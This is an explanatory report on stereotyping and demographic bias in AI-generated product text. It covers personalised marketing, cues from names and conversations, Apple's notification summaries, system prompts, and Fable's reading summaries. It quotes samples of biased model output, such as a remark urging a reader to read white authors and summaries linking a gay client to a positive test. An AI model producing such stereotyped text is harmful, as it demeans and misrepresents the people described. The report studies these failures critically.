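All three models used more certain wording for men. The differences were statistically significant but modest, roughly equivalent to one message in 15 using "will" for a man where the woman's version used "might". The overall index was significantly higher for men with GPT-4o and Llama, but not with Mistral.

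The other two terms, commands and agency, don't consistently show more forceful messages for men. On average, every model put slightly more commands into the messages for women. Only 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained a verb that counted towards agency, so almost all of its gap comes from certainty.

The word counts are crude, too. The list of hedges includes "can", so "Together, we can power progress" counts as hesitant, though few readers would take it that way. In another of Islam's examples, "We've seen storms worsen", the program seems to have counted the noun "storms" as a high-agency verb. The index measures only wording, and Islam didn't test whether the messages persuaded anyone.

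The results for the index don't support the claims in the paper's summary that messages to younger people were more assertive and that adding context amplified the differences. GPT-4o and Llama had their highest averages for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral for people over 65. Islam didn't calculate the index for the messages without context, so its values with and without context can't be compared. The finding about formality is better supported, as all three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group.

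### Odds and frequency

Islam also uses an odds ratio to compare how often particular words appear in messages to men and to women. The paper's worked example has an arithmetic mistake, and the explanation after it confuses two quantities.

In an invented example, "driven" accounts for 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of the 600 in messages to women. Its frequency, or share of all the adjectives, is 5% for men and about 1.7% for women, so it is three times as frequent in the messages to men.

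Odds compare the adjectives that are "driven" with those that aren't. For men, that is 25 to 475. Islam adds 1 to each number so that a word missing from one group's messages doesn't cause a division by zero:

Odds for men = (25 + 1) ÷ (475 + 1) = 26 ÷ 476 = 0.0546

Odds for women = (10 + 1) ÷ (590 + 1) = 11 ÷ 591 = 0.0186

Odds ratio = 0.0546 ÷ 0.0186 = 2.93

The paper gives 2.47 and concludes that "driven" is about 2.5 times more frequent for men. The correct odds ratio is close to the ratio of frequencies because the word is rare in both groups. For a common word, the two can differ widely. If a word made up half of the adjectives for men and a quarter of those for women, it would be twice as frequent for men, but the odds ratio without the added 1s would be 3. A team that reads an odds ratio of 3 as "three times as often" can overstate a difference.

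The mistake doesn't affect the paper's findings, since the numbers are only an illustration. The small samples are a bigger concern. In the version without context, Mistral's odds ratio for assertive words such as "ambitious" was 4.20 in favour of men, but this is based on eight messages for each gender. The odds ratios for age can't all be right, because for every model they show words of warmth as more common in each of the four age groups than in the other three combined.

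### Slogans for a savings product

Companies are most likely to ask for text aimed at a group when they are marketing. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 17 groups. The baseline group was "any individual", and the others were defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education. The prompts differed only in how they described the group.

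| Target in the prompt | One of the slogans |
|---|---|
| Any individual | "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" |
| A male individual | "Savings made easy, man-style!" |
| A female individual | "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" |
| Divorced individuals | "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce: Our savings solution for your fresh start!" |
| Individuals who have a PhD | "Saving Smarter, Investing Wiser - For the Brilliant Minds with PhDs!" |

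The product is the same savings account in every row, so the reference to beauty in the slogan for women comes from an idea about women, not from the account. None of the slogans contains an insult, and the one for women sounds supportive, but it implies that women need empowering before they can save.

Yilmaz and Ashqar also counted four kinds of words: empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalization. They report that slogans for women had 14% "relative bias" in empowerment words, compared with 3.5% for men. I would not rely on these percentages. For all four kinds of words, the figure for women is about four times the figure for men, and the figure for non-binary people is exactly the same as for men. The ratios between the three age groups are also the same for every kind of word, as are the ratios between the three income groups. Separate counts of different words would rarely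 produce such a regular pattern. They also write that financial terms were more common in slogans for men, which contradicts their own table.

The paper prints one slogan for each group. These examples show what the model can produce when a prompt names a group, but not how often it produces such slogans.

Both of these studies used prompts for a message aimed at a particular kind of person. A model that changes the message is therefore following the prompt, and the problem is what it changes. The differences might be smaller in a fitness app that only includes the user's gender in a profile, since that is a weaker hint.

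### What a model infers from a name

Many apps give the model the user's name just so that it can write a greeting. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether the name also affects the model's other output. They put 900 names associated with 30 cultures into the system prompt and asked for suggestions about things like food, clothing and rituals. The models shifted their suggestions towards the culture they associated with the name, more strongly for some cultures than for others.

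A recipe app could keep suggesting Japanese dishes to a user called Yuki, although she grew up in São Paulo and has never asked for one. Names are a poor guide to how people live, because people also get them through marriage, adoption or a grandparent's migration, and parents sometimes choose a name just because they like the sound.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* provides the most reassuring evidence about names. It compared six models' responses, across 66 kinds of task, to users whose names suggested different genders or one of four racial and ethnic groups. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

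The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Pawar and colleagues looked for any cultural assumption, whereas OpenAI counted harmful stereotypes. Suggesting miso soup to a user named Yuki would probably count in the first study but not in the second. OpenAI notes that its study mainly covered English, common American names and two genders, and that information other than names probably affects the responses.

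### What a model infers from earlier requests

A model that isn't given a user's name can still guess their demographic group from what they ask about. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In some, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group. For example, a user might say they love miso soup and ask what else to try. In others, the user asked about neutral topics, such as bread or watching films.

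The researchers then looked for signs that the model had made assumptions about a user's identity. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to identify the user's group from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They also examined the model's answers to direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and to indirect prompts, such as a request for a story about the user.

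When asked directly after conversations full of stereotyped topics, the models named the matching group in at most 2% of their answers. The probe, however, classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral topics. For Llama, the figure was 24.6% with stereotypically Asian topics and zero with neutral ones.

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so these percentages don't measure how often users would notice a difference. But some answers to indirect questions also changed. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user hadn't mentioned being Korean. A product team that checks for assumptions by asking the model what it knows about the user would have missed this.

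Stating the user's identity only partly solved the problem. When users gave their gender at the start and then brought up topics associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's indirect answers also became 8 to 26 percentage points more likely to mention the stereotyped gender. So a man who tells a shopping assistant his gender and then asks about clothing design could still get suggestions written for a woman.

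The researchers largely corrected this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. When the user hadn't stated one, adjusting it towards "no information" generally made the model's indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't make these adjustments.

All three models are small and old by current standards, and the conversations contained far more stereotyped topics than most real ones would. But a product with a long memory could collect as many from months of searches and purchases.

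### Why one test isn't enough

A team might test for racial bias by changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" in a prompt and comparing the messages. The result would show something about how the product handles those names, but may not show much about how it treats Black and white users.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of indicating that an American user is Black or white: a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation, and a request written in African American English. For gender, they used all of these except the dialect. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

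The type of cue affected the answers more than the user's race did. With the same cue, the answers changed in almost the same way for Black and white users, with a correlation of 0.98. The changes were less similar when the cues differed but the race was the same, with a correlation of only 0.66.

Sometimes even which group got the better answers depended on the cue. The tests covered nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine for race, and eight of the nine for gender, the answers clearly favoured one group with at least one cue and the other group with another. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result isn't necessarily right, but a team that had run only one of these tests wouldn't have known that the others gave different results.

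One reason is that models recognise some cues better than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's low rate for names may therefore not hold for an app that states the user's race or gender outright.

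A cue can also affect a model's answer without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models. Reading difficulty, which varies with the cue, also predicted the answers. A support assistant could therefore respond differently to customers who write differently, even if it has no information about who they are.

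These prompts allowed only a yes, a no or a number as an answer, so they don't show how the wording of a notification would change. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on seven models, using four writing and advice tasks that are closer to product text. Results for the different cues were similar overall, but still differed enough to change conclusions about bias. It therefore makes sense for a product team to test the cues that its own prompts contain. If an app gives the model a user's name, age and last 20 searches, a test that changes only the name would miss any bias linked to the age or the searches.

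### Useful tailoring and stereotyping

Some tailoring by age or gender is useful. A pharmacy app can reasonably remind people over 65 about a vaccine recommended from that age, because the advice depends on age. But an app that suggests a gentle walk to a user because they are 67 is using age as a substitute for fitness. Many people of that age would enjoy the walk, but the app could have asked about the user's fitness or checked their recent workouts.

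A message that is useful in one place can be intrusive in another. "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce" would suit a page that someone found by searching for financial advice after a divorce. The same message could be painful as a phone notification from a bank that has noticed a customer's change in marital status, especially if someone else sees the screen.

Using group averages can be reasonable when a product has no other information about a new user. If most customers in an age group buy a certain kind of shoe, showing that shoe first will probably help more people than it annoys. A wrong guess about the order of a list does little harm, and the user may never notice it. But a sentence such as "Perfect for busy mums like you" makes the guess explicit, and it may be shown to a woman who has no children or has lost one.

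Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that inferences about users can be beneficial, but argue that they shouldn't rest on stereotypes alone. They want users to know when a model has inferred their identity and to control whether it affects the response. An app could show a list of assumptions that the user can correct or delete. A preference the user has stated, such as "vegetarian" or "short workouts", requires less guesswork than a demographic category and is usually more informative.

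Many products can also greet users by name without giving the model their personal details. The model can write "Good morning, {name}!" and the product can fill in the name afterward, so the model has no name from which to infer a culture or gender.

Grammatical gender makes it harder to keep messages the same for all users. A Spanish app may ask users how to address them so that it can choose between "seguro" and "segura". If the app puts the answer into the prompt, the model may also soften the message for women. A safer method is to have the model write masculine, feminine and neutral versions in one request, with instructions to change only the grammar, and let the program choose among them. This keeps the user's choice out of the prompt, and the team can compare the three versions to check that nothing else has changed.

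## Summaries and notifications that add stereotypes

To fit a message into a line or two on a lock screen, the model has to choose which details to keep and sometimes decide what an unclear sentence meant. Either choice can give the summary a bias that the message didn't have.

Suppose a neighbourhood app shortens "A Hispanic man found the missing dog by the canal" to "Hispanic man finds dog", but shortens the same post about a White man to "Man finds dog". Both summaries are accurate, and neither is objectionable on its own. But someone who reads dozens of them will keep seeing Hispanic people's ethnicity mentioned and seldom White people's. This pattern presents White people as the default, an exclusionary norm that was not in the original posts.

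Ambiguous sentences cause a different problem. In "The surgeon texted the nurse because she was running late", either person could be late. To shorten this to "Nurse running late", a model has to treat "she" as the nurse, and the summary doesn't show that the original was ambiguous. A reader of the original might make the same guess but could see that it was a guess. The model could have kept the ambiguity by writing "Surgeon texted nurse, she's late", whereas a translator into Spanish often has to choose a gender.

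Apple's notification summaries have publicly misreported news by shortening it too freely. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) mentions a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu that became "Netanyahu arrested". *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that a notification in January 2025 said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a Brazilian player. The Nadal summary attached a personal detail to the wrong person, though it wasn't a stereotype.

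The usual quality checks can miss both kinds of bias. *Gender Bias in News Summarization* notes that most earlier evaluations of summarising models looked at content selection, faithfulness to the source, grammar and coherence. "Hispanic man finds dog" would pass a check for faithfulness, because the problem is visible only when the summary is compared with that of the other post.

### One story with four ethnicities

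The most direct evidence comes from *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), in which the nonprofit AI Forensics studied the language model that runs on Apple devices. The model has about three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

For the ethnicity test, the researchers prepared 200 fictitious news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity. Each story had four versions, and the model summarised every version ten times. That makes 200 × 4 × 10 = 8,000 summaries, or 2,000 for each ethnicity. The Decoder gives the results:

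| Main character | Summaries that kept the ethnicity | Summaries that dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| White | 53% | 47% |
| Black | 64% | 36% |
| Hispanic | 86% | 14% |
| Asian | 89% | 11% |

The model was therefore more than four times as likely to drop "White" as "Asian". This was a swap test, so the subject of the stories can't explain the difference. The 2,000 summaries for each ethnicity came from only 200 stories, and summaries of the same story are likely to be similar. Even if each set of 2,000 is treated as 200 independent results, the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although the gap between White and Black characters would be only narrowly significant.

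The test shows which ethnicities the model kept in its short summaries. AppleInsider took the result to mean that the model assumes most people are White, but the test can't show that, because every story stated the ethnicity.

The model may well have learned to drop "White" because the word is less informative in a country where most people are White, but that doesn't make ethnicity relevant to a story about a lost dog. Keeping ethnicity for everyone or dropping it for everyone would remove the difference. Dropping it seems better for most notifications, except when the message is about ethnicity, such as a report of racial discrimination.

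The researchers also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%. It also referred to men by surname alone more often, which other research links to higher perceived status. A work app that did the same might report that "Sarah and Patel" had approved a budget when the original gave both people's full names.

The headline result is weaker evidence than the ethnicity result. Real headlines about men and women differ in more than gender, and a surname is often enough to identify a president or a famous footballer. If more of the men were that well known, their fame rather than their gender could explain why the model shortened their names.

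### Deciding who "she" is

The largest test had about 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. They resemble the WinoMT sentences that researchers use to test translation, but in WinoMT the context shows who the pronoun refers to. A good summary of these scenarios would not assign the pronoun to either person.

Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those assignments followed a gender stereotype, such as "she" for the nurse or "he" for the surgeon. The 67% doesn't apply to all the scenarios, so the two figures have to be multiplied:

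Stereotyped assignments = 0.77 × 0.67 = 0.52, or 52% of all scenarios

Assignments against the stereotype = 0.77 × 0.33 = 0.25, or 25%

Left open = 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, or 23%

The model guessed too often, and its guesses tended to follow the stereotype. If it had guessed as often but without favouring either option, about 38.5% of the scenarios would have ended in a stereotyped assignment by chance. Its preference for the stereotype therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 52 percentage points. A developer would prevent more stereotyped assignments by getting the model to leave ambiguous pronouns unresolved than by balancing its guesses.

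According to The Decoder, the model's assignments closely followed the real share of women in each American job. Its guesses are therefore better than random, because if most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, "she" probably means the nurse. But a notification presents the guess as something the sender wrote, and the mistakes mostly affect people in jobs where their gender is rare. A mistake can also put the blame on the wrong person, as when "The surgeon told the nurse that she had made a mistake" becomes "Nurse made a mistake" but the surgeon was a woman admitting her own error.

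### Other groups, and a smaller model from Google

Another 900 scenarios covered eight other social dimensions, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. In one, a text mentions two panellists, one of whom doesn't know the topic. The model wrote that it was the panellist with short stature. In another, one of two clients has tested positive, and the model wrote that it was the gay client. The model also linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant applicant as unfit for work.

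AI Forensics ran the same comparison with Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a third as many parameters. The last column of this table is the product of the two before it.

| Test and model | Summaries that made an unsupported assignment | Share of those that followed a stereotype | Stereotyped share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, Apple | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| Social scenarios, Apple | 15% | 72% | 11% |
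| Social scenarios, Gemma3-1B | 6% | 59% | 3.5% |

Apple's model produced about three times as many stereotyped summaries as Gemma in the social scenarios, mainly because it made unsupported assignments 2.5 times as often. Its unsupported assignments were also more likely to follow a stereotype (72% compared with 59%), but this difference contributes much less and is less certain. If each model summarised each scenario once, Gemma made about 54 unsupported assignments, of which about 32 followed a stereotype. That is close enough to half that Gemma may have had no tendency to follow stereotypes. Apple's model made about 135, of which about 97 followed a stereotype, which is very unlikely to be chance.

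Mistakes were much less common in the social scenarios than in the job scenarios, but they are worse. Identifying the wrong person as late is a nuisance, whereas a false statement that a gay man has tested positive could harm him badly if someone else sees the phone.

Gemma's result shows that a small model can invent associations less often than Apple's did. The published comparison covers only invented associations, so it doesn't show that Gemma is the better summariser. A model that copies most of a message will seldom invent anything, but its summaries may be too long to be useful.

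Press accounts say the study covered "more than 10,000" summaries. That figure seems too low for a study that included 70,000 job scenarios, unless the researchers left those out of the total. AI Forensics' page gives the size of each test but no total. The percentages don't depend on the total, but they aren't all shares of the same 10,000 summaries.

### What the tests can show about everyday messages

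AppleInsider mainly objects that the researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous texts, which may seldom resemble real messages. AI Forensics accepts that its scenarios are artificial and that people may write real notifications differently. The 52% rate therefore applies only to messages with this kind of ambiguity, and nobody has measured how common those are.

Suppose one message in 1,000 mentions two people in different jobs and has an unclear pronoun, and the built-in summaries behave like the tested model. Roughly one summary in 1,900 would then assign the pronoun to one of the two people in line with a stereotype. Someone who received 50 summaries a day would see one of these every five or six weeks, and it would probably look like an ordinary notification. The total across all of Apple's users would still be large.

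Messages may also be ambiguous more often to a model than to people. If someone texts a friend "She's not coming", both probably know who "she" is from an earlier phone call, but a model given only the last few messages lacks that information. The friend may notice if the model guesses wrong, but a manager skimming summaries of messages between people she hardly knows probably won't.

The objection about ambiguity doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, because its stories stated the ethnicity outright. But they were invented news stories, and few people mention a friend's ethnicity in a text message, so the result seems most relevant to apps that summarise news, incident reports or neighbourhood posts.

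AppleInsider also points out that the researchers built their own app on Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives outside developers access to the on-device model. An Apple employee confirmed in *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the framework could reach only that model and never sent work to Apple's servers.

However, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) explains that Apple's own features combine the model with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that specialise it for one task. Apple (2024) describes separate adapters for summarising emails, messages and notifications, which it trained on selected summaries written by larger models. These adapters could make the built-in summaries more careful, or they could have learned to guess if the larger models guessed. The study can't show which is true, so headlines saying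 that Apple sends stereotypes to millions of devices go further than the evidence.

Apple acknowledged in 2024 that summaries sometimes lose important nuance, and reported that its summarisation adapter avoided amplifying sensitive content in more than 99% of examples designed to provoke it. But a summary that merely keeps the word "Asian" doesn't amplify anything, so this kind of test could easily miss differences in how summaries treat ethnic groups.

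The evidence is more direct for outside apps because they use the same framework as the study. For example, Apple (2025) says that a journaling app called Gratitude uses the framework to write weekly summaries of users' challenges and successes. An entry about an argument between two colleagues could easily leave unclear who started it. A developer who doesn't need an actual summary could avoid the problem by showing the opening words of the message, since the sender wrote them, although the preview may stop at an awkward point.

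### Apple's response and its newer models

Neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder reported a reply from Apple to the study. Apple had already turned off summaries for news apps after the BBC complained about false headlines, but the suspension didn't cover personal messages. 9to5Mac reports that the news summaries returned in iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software, with a warning about errors. A warning gives readers little help with a stereotyped assignment, since they can't tell which part of the summary to doubt without opening the original.

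AI Forensics argues that this should also concern regulators. It says Apple's model counts as a general-purpose model under the European Union's AI Act, and that its reach might put it in the stricter category for models with systemic risk. At the time of the study, Apple hadn't signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and was still in a two-year transition period.

AI Forensics' percentages describe a model that Apple has since replaced. In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of models, built in collaboration with Google. It included a new three-billion-parameter model for devices and a 20-billion-parameter model for Apple's most capable hardware. The software updates came out on 14 September, according to Apple (2026).

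Apple's graders preferred the new small model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. The announcement includes no figures for stereotypes in summaries. In it, Apple promises to work continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, but it had published the same sentence in 2024, before AI Forensics ran its tests. Notebookcheck's *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* (2026) reports that Apple gave the new Siri instructions about bias, but these concern the assistant's behaviour rather than notification summaries.

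## Prompts as a source of bias in product text

A feature that generates text at run time starts from a prompt, and someone usually wrote that prompt long before the user opened the app. If the writer assumed something about the app's users, the model receives the assumption with every request. An invented recipe app might use three kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
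| System prompt | "You help busy mums cook quick family dinners." | The app's developers |
| Template | "Suggest a dinner for {name}, who last cooked {recipe}." | The developers, but not every filled-in version |
| Suggested prompt | A button marked "What can I cook for my husband?" | Everyone who opens the screen |

The program fills in a template's placeholders before sending the text to the model. When the user taps a suggested prompt, the program sends it to the model as if the user had typed it.

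An app's developer may not see every instruction the model receives. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe prompts as layers. The company that makes the model adds instructions, the app's developer adds more, and the user's message comes last. Each party normally sees only the part it wrote, so a developer who notices a bias may not be able to tell whose instructions caused it.

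### One assumption in every output

With the system prompt in the table, a man who lives alone might ask for a lentil recipe and get one for four that "the kids will love". A stereotype from the training text appears in only some outputs, but the prompt's reference to busy mums is included in every request.

A swap test could easily miss the problem. If a tester changes the user's name from Emma to Daniel, both requests still carry the same system prompt, and both answers may mention the kids. The comparison then shows no difference, so someone has to read the prompt.

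A developer might ask a model to "write a system prompt for a quick-dinner app" without saying who the customers are. The model may fill that gap, much as it does in a product description, by guessing that they are mums, which the developer may never have considered. If the developer reads the fluent result, changes a word or two and saves it, the guess becomes a standing instruction.

The closest evidence comes from image generators, some of which use a language model to interpret and expand the user's request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that use a language model this way with four that don't, on 1,024 prompts about people in various jobs. The first group followed the requests more closely, but the people in their pictures were less varied. When the researchers decoded the language model's version of a neutral request, it often contained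 gendered words that the user hadn't written. Removing the system prompt made such words much rarer. The decoded descriptions matched the people in the pictures only 64% of the time, while random guesses between two genders would match about half the time.

The draft may also depend on who asks for it. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 build 800 websites from requests that gave the developer's name and age. In a sample of 120 personal sites, DeepSeek listed woodworking as a skill for all 15 older men and knitting or crocheting for all 15 older women, and listed neither for anyone else. GPT-4.1 listed web development for nine of the 15 young men and two of the 15 young women, and web design for eight of the young women and none of the young men.

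Some guessing about the owner is expected when a model builds a personal website, but GPT-4.1 also put clothing in 19 of the online shops it built for young men, compared with one to four for each other group. The study didn't cover prompts, though a coding tool that remembers a developer's age and gender could introduce similar guesses into a prompt template. Drafting prompts in a new session with the tool's memory off would remove that source of bias.

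### Describing the user in the system prompt

Some templates state the user's identity so that the model can adapt its answers. Neumann and colleagues tested six older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They described the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Buddhists, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The model then wrote a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups, and a program scored how negative each description was.

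Gap for a described group = most negative score − least negative score, across all the users

If a description of centrists scored 0.7 when the user was a socialist and 0.1 when the user was a Buddhist, the gap would be at least 0.6. The average gap was larger with the identity in the system prompt for every model except GPT-4o mini. The largest increase was 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In a separate test on ranking decisions, the system prompt identified the user as Black, and Gemini 1.5 Pro began its answer with "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants". When the user gave the same information in a message, the model answered in formal English.

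Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to the position of the information, but the two versions also differed in wording. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message contained only "I am" and the name of the group. That instruction could account for much of the effect. The study is still a useful warning to product teams, because a line like "adapt your tone to {user_group}" is easy to write and gives the model much the same instruction.

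### Fable's reading summaries

A template can produce offensive text about a group without any field for the user's identity. Fable, an app for tracking books and joining online book clubs, had a model write short summaries of what its users read. Hershberger (2025), in *Fable App Generated Bigoted Reader Summaries*, quotes the company's explanation that it wanted them to "playfully roast your taste". The Star's *Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages*, a reprint of a New York Times report, and The Daily Dot's *‘What the actual what?’* together give the sequence of events:

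- **29 December 2024:** Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit who had just finished three books by Black authors, saw a summary that ended "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?"
- **30 December:** She posted a screenshot on Threads, a social network. Fable replied that a team would work on the problem. Other readers shared their own summaries, including one that said a reader's books about disabled people "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth".
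- **2 January 2025:** Chris Gallello, Fable's head of product, apologised in a video. He promised to remove the "playfulness", label the summaries as AI-generated, let users opt out, and add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
- **3 January:** Fable's head of community, Kim Marsh Allee, said the company was removing every feature that used AI, including the summaries and a separate year-end review.

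Landymore reports in *Book App Alarmed as Its AI Starts Mocking Users for Reading Books* that Allee told Wired that Fable had already "removed the part of the model that playfully roasts the reader" as a first fix. Many users still wanted the AI gone, and Trammell deleted the app. She pointed out that an opt-out and a feedback button don't prevent more offensive summaries.

Press reports usually call these year-end summaries, but Trammell had received others about her Christmas reading only days earlier. The model's assessment of her taste therefore seems to have been based on a handful of recent books rather than a year of reading.

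Fable confirmed that it wanted its end-of-year reading summaries to tease people, that the model wrote them from book descriptions, and that its filters for offensive language and topics had failed. Lit Hub's *Fable’s AI-generated end-of-year reading summaries veered into bigotry* adds that the software came from OpenAI.

The instruction to roast readers plausibly caused the remarks, but this is an inference. A model told to tease someone about their books has to pick out something distinctive, and if three descriptions in a row mention Black authors or characters, that is the obvious choice. The model could have produced the remarks without any information about Trammell's race. Landymore describes the model as "defying its guardrails", but if the prompt asked for a roast, the model was also following its instructions.

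None of these accounts includes the prompt. Fable announced a day after the video that it was removing the whole feature, so it isn't publicly known whether summaries without the teasing would have been harmless. The number of offensive summaries is also unclear, since Allee mentioned two users while readers described several cases.

### Do instructions to avoid bias work?

The easiest remedy is to add a line such as "don't use stereotypes" to the prompt. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) tested such a line in *The LLM Wears Prada*. They gave five models the Amazon purchase histories of American shoppers and asked whether each buyer was male or female. They requested a guess and a short explanation in the plain prompt, and an answer that was "unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" in the other.

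The ban on stereotypes barely affected how well the models guessed, lowering their average F1, an accuracy score on which 1 is perfect, from 0.69 to 0.68. They gave no usable answer for 2% to 7% of buyers, depending on the model. The models explained their guesses more cautiously but relied on similar evidence. Google's Gemma 3, for example, still cited electronic cables as something men often buy, then added that this was only a statistical tendency.

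This was a hard test for the instruction, because guessing a person's gender from a shopping list relies almost entirely on generalisations about men and women. Few product features need such a guess. The second prompt also dropped the request for an explanation, so the ban wasn't the only change. Even so, a team that saw only the more careful tone might wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

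Other tests also found that instructions don't reliably prevent bias. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise informal language or non-standard English when marking students' work, and both still marked it down. *Bias after Prompting* tried several prompts designed to reduce bias and found none that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) found that rewording a prompt can change which model looks least biased, and that prompts which reduce bias can make a model worse at its task. An instruction that helped in one product therefore needs to be tested again in another.

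Instructions written for a particular request have worked better. Park and colleagues had the language model identify the stereotypes that a request was likely to trigger and write a new system prompt to counter them. For "a female data engineer", the person stays a woman, but her age and ethnicity can vary. This made the people pictured more varied at every level of detail in the request, with almost no loss of image quality. A single notification can't show variety as a set of pictures can, so the equivalent for interface text would usually be to leave out details like age and ethnicity.

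Specific instructions can also improve a translation's tone. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), GPT-4.5 translated five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor, using three prompts. Fifty native speakers rated the translations from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply | How the email addresses the supervisor |
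|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate" only | 5.52 | 5.41 | First name with a polite suffix |
| Names the two roles and asks for a respectful tone | 5.72 | 5.55 | Family name with a polite suffix |
| Adds rules of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 | Family name with a job title |

The gains are small, and the difference between the last two prompts wasn't statistically significant. The study measured tone, not bias, and the longest prompt could itself introduce bias. Some of its rules specify exactly what to write, such as a surname and a job title. Others are generalisations about Japanese people, such as that the country is "collectivist" and that lower-status people apologise more. With this prompt, the model added "my failure to check properly" to a request for more time, although the American had blamed an out-of-date dashboard. The same rules in a template for a mobile game would probably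 make messages to Japanese players stiff and oddly apologetic.

### Suggested prompts

There seems to be no published audit that counts stereotypes in suggested prompts, the questions that products offer as buttons. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which classifies biases in AI systems, lists leading questions as one way a prompt can bias an answer, and gives the example "Why are [group] bad at science?" The question presupposes the stereotype, and a model may explain it instead of disputing it.

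A company is unlikely to put that on a button, but it could use a milder version. A budgeting app might offer women "How do I stop overspending on clothes?" and men "How do I start investing?" When users tap the button, the chat shows the question as their own message, although they didn't choose the wording.

A team can read fixed button text before release, but some products generate suggestions from a user's data. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media* (2026) reports that after an American woman posted a video of her daughter on Instagram, Meta's AI suggested questions that revealed personal information about her children. The entry is an AI-written summary, and the complaint was about privacy, not stereotypes. But a system that builds questions from such data could also base them on a guess about someone's religion or ethnicity.

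### Rewriting a risky template

Suppose a reading app uses this template, which is invented but has the same aim as Fable's summaries:

```
You are a witty friend who knows {name} well.
{name} is a {age}-year-old {gender} from {country}.
Books finished this year: {titles_and_descriptions}
Write two sentences that playfully roast {name}'s taste
and say what {name} should read next.
Be unbiased and don't be offensive.
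```

A safer version gives the model less information and a narrower job:

```
Write two friendly sentences about a reader's year, for a reading app.
Books finished: {book_count}
Busiest month: {busiest_month}
Most-read genre: {genre}
Use only these facts, and address the reader as "you".
Any joke must be about the number of books or the month.
Don't describe the reader or the authors.
Don't recommend books or suggest that anything is missing.
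```

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Drop the "witty friend who knows {name} well" | The model doesn't know the reader, so it would have to invent the familiarity. |
| Drop the name, age, gender and country | The summary doesn't need them, and each invites a guess. The program can print the name above the text. |
| Replace the book descriptions with three facts | Descriptions often mention race, disability or sexuality, which the model could turn into the joke. |
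| Take {genre} from a fixed list, such as mystery, history and romance | A label like "Black literature" would bring the same problem back. |
| Joke about numbers, not taste | A joke about taste can become a joke about the people in the books. |
| Drop the reading advice | The remark about white authors was a piece of advice. |
| Replace "be unbiased" with specific limits | The model has clearer instructions, and a tester can check whether it followed them. |

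Adding the title of the longest book to the prompt could lead the model to write an offensive joke. A joke that the book "could double as a doorstop" would suit a fantasy novel but not the Bible or a memoir of genocide, and the model might not recognise the difference from the title alone.

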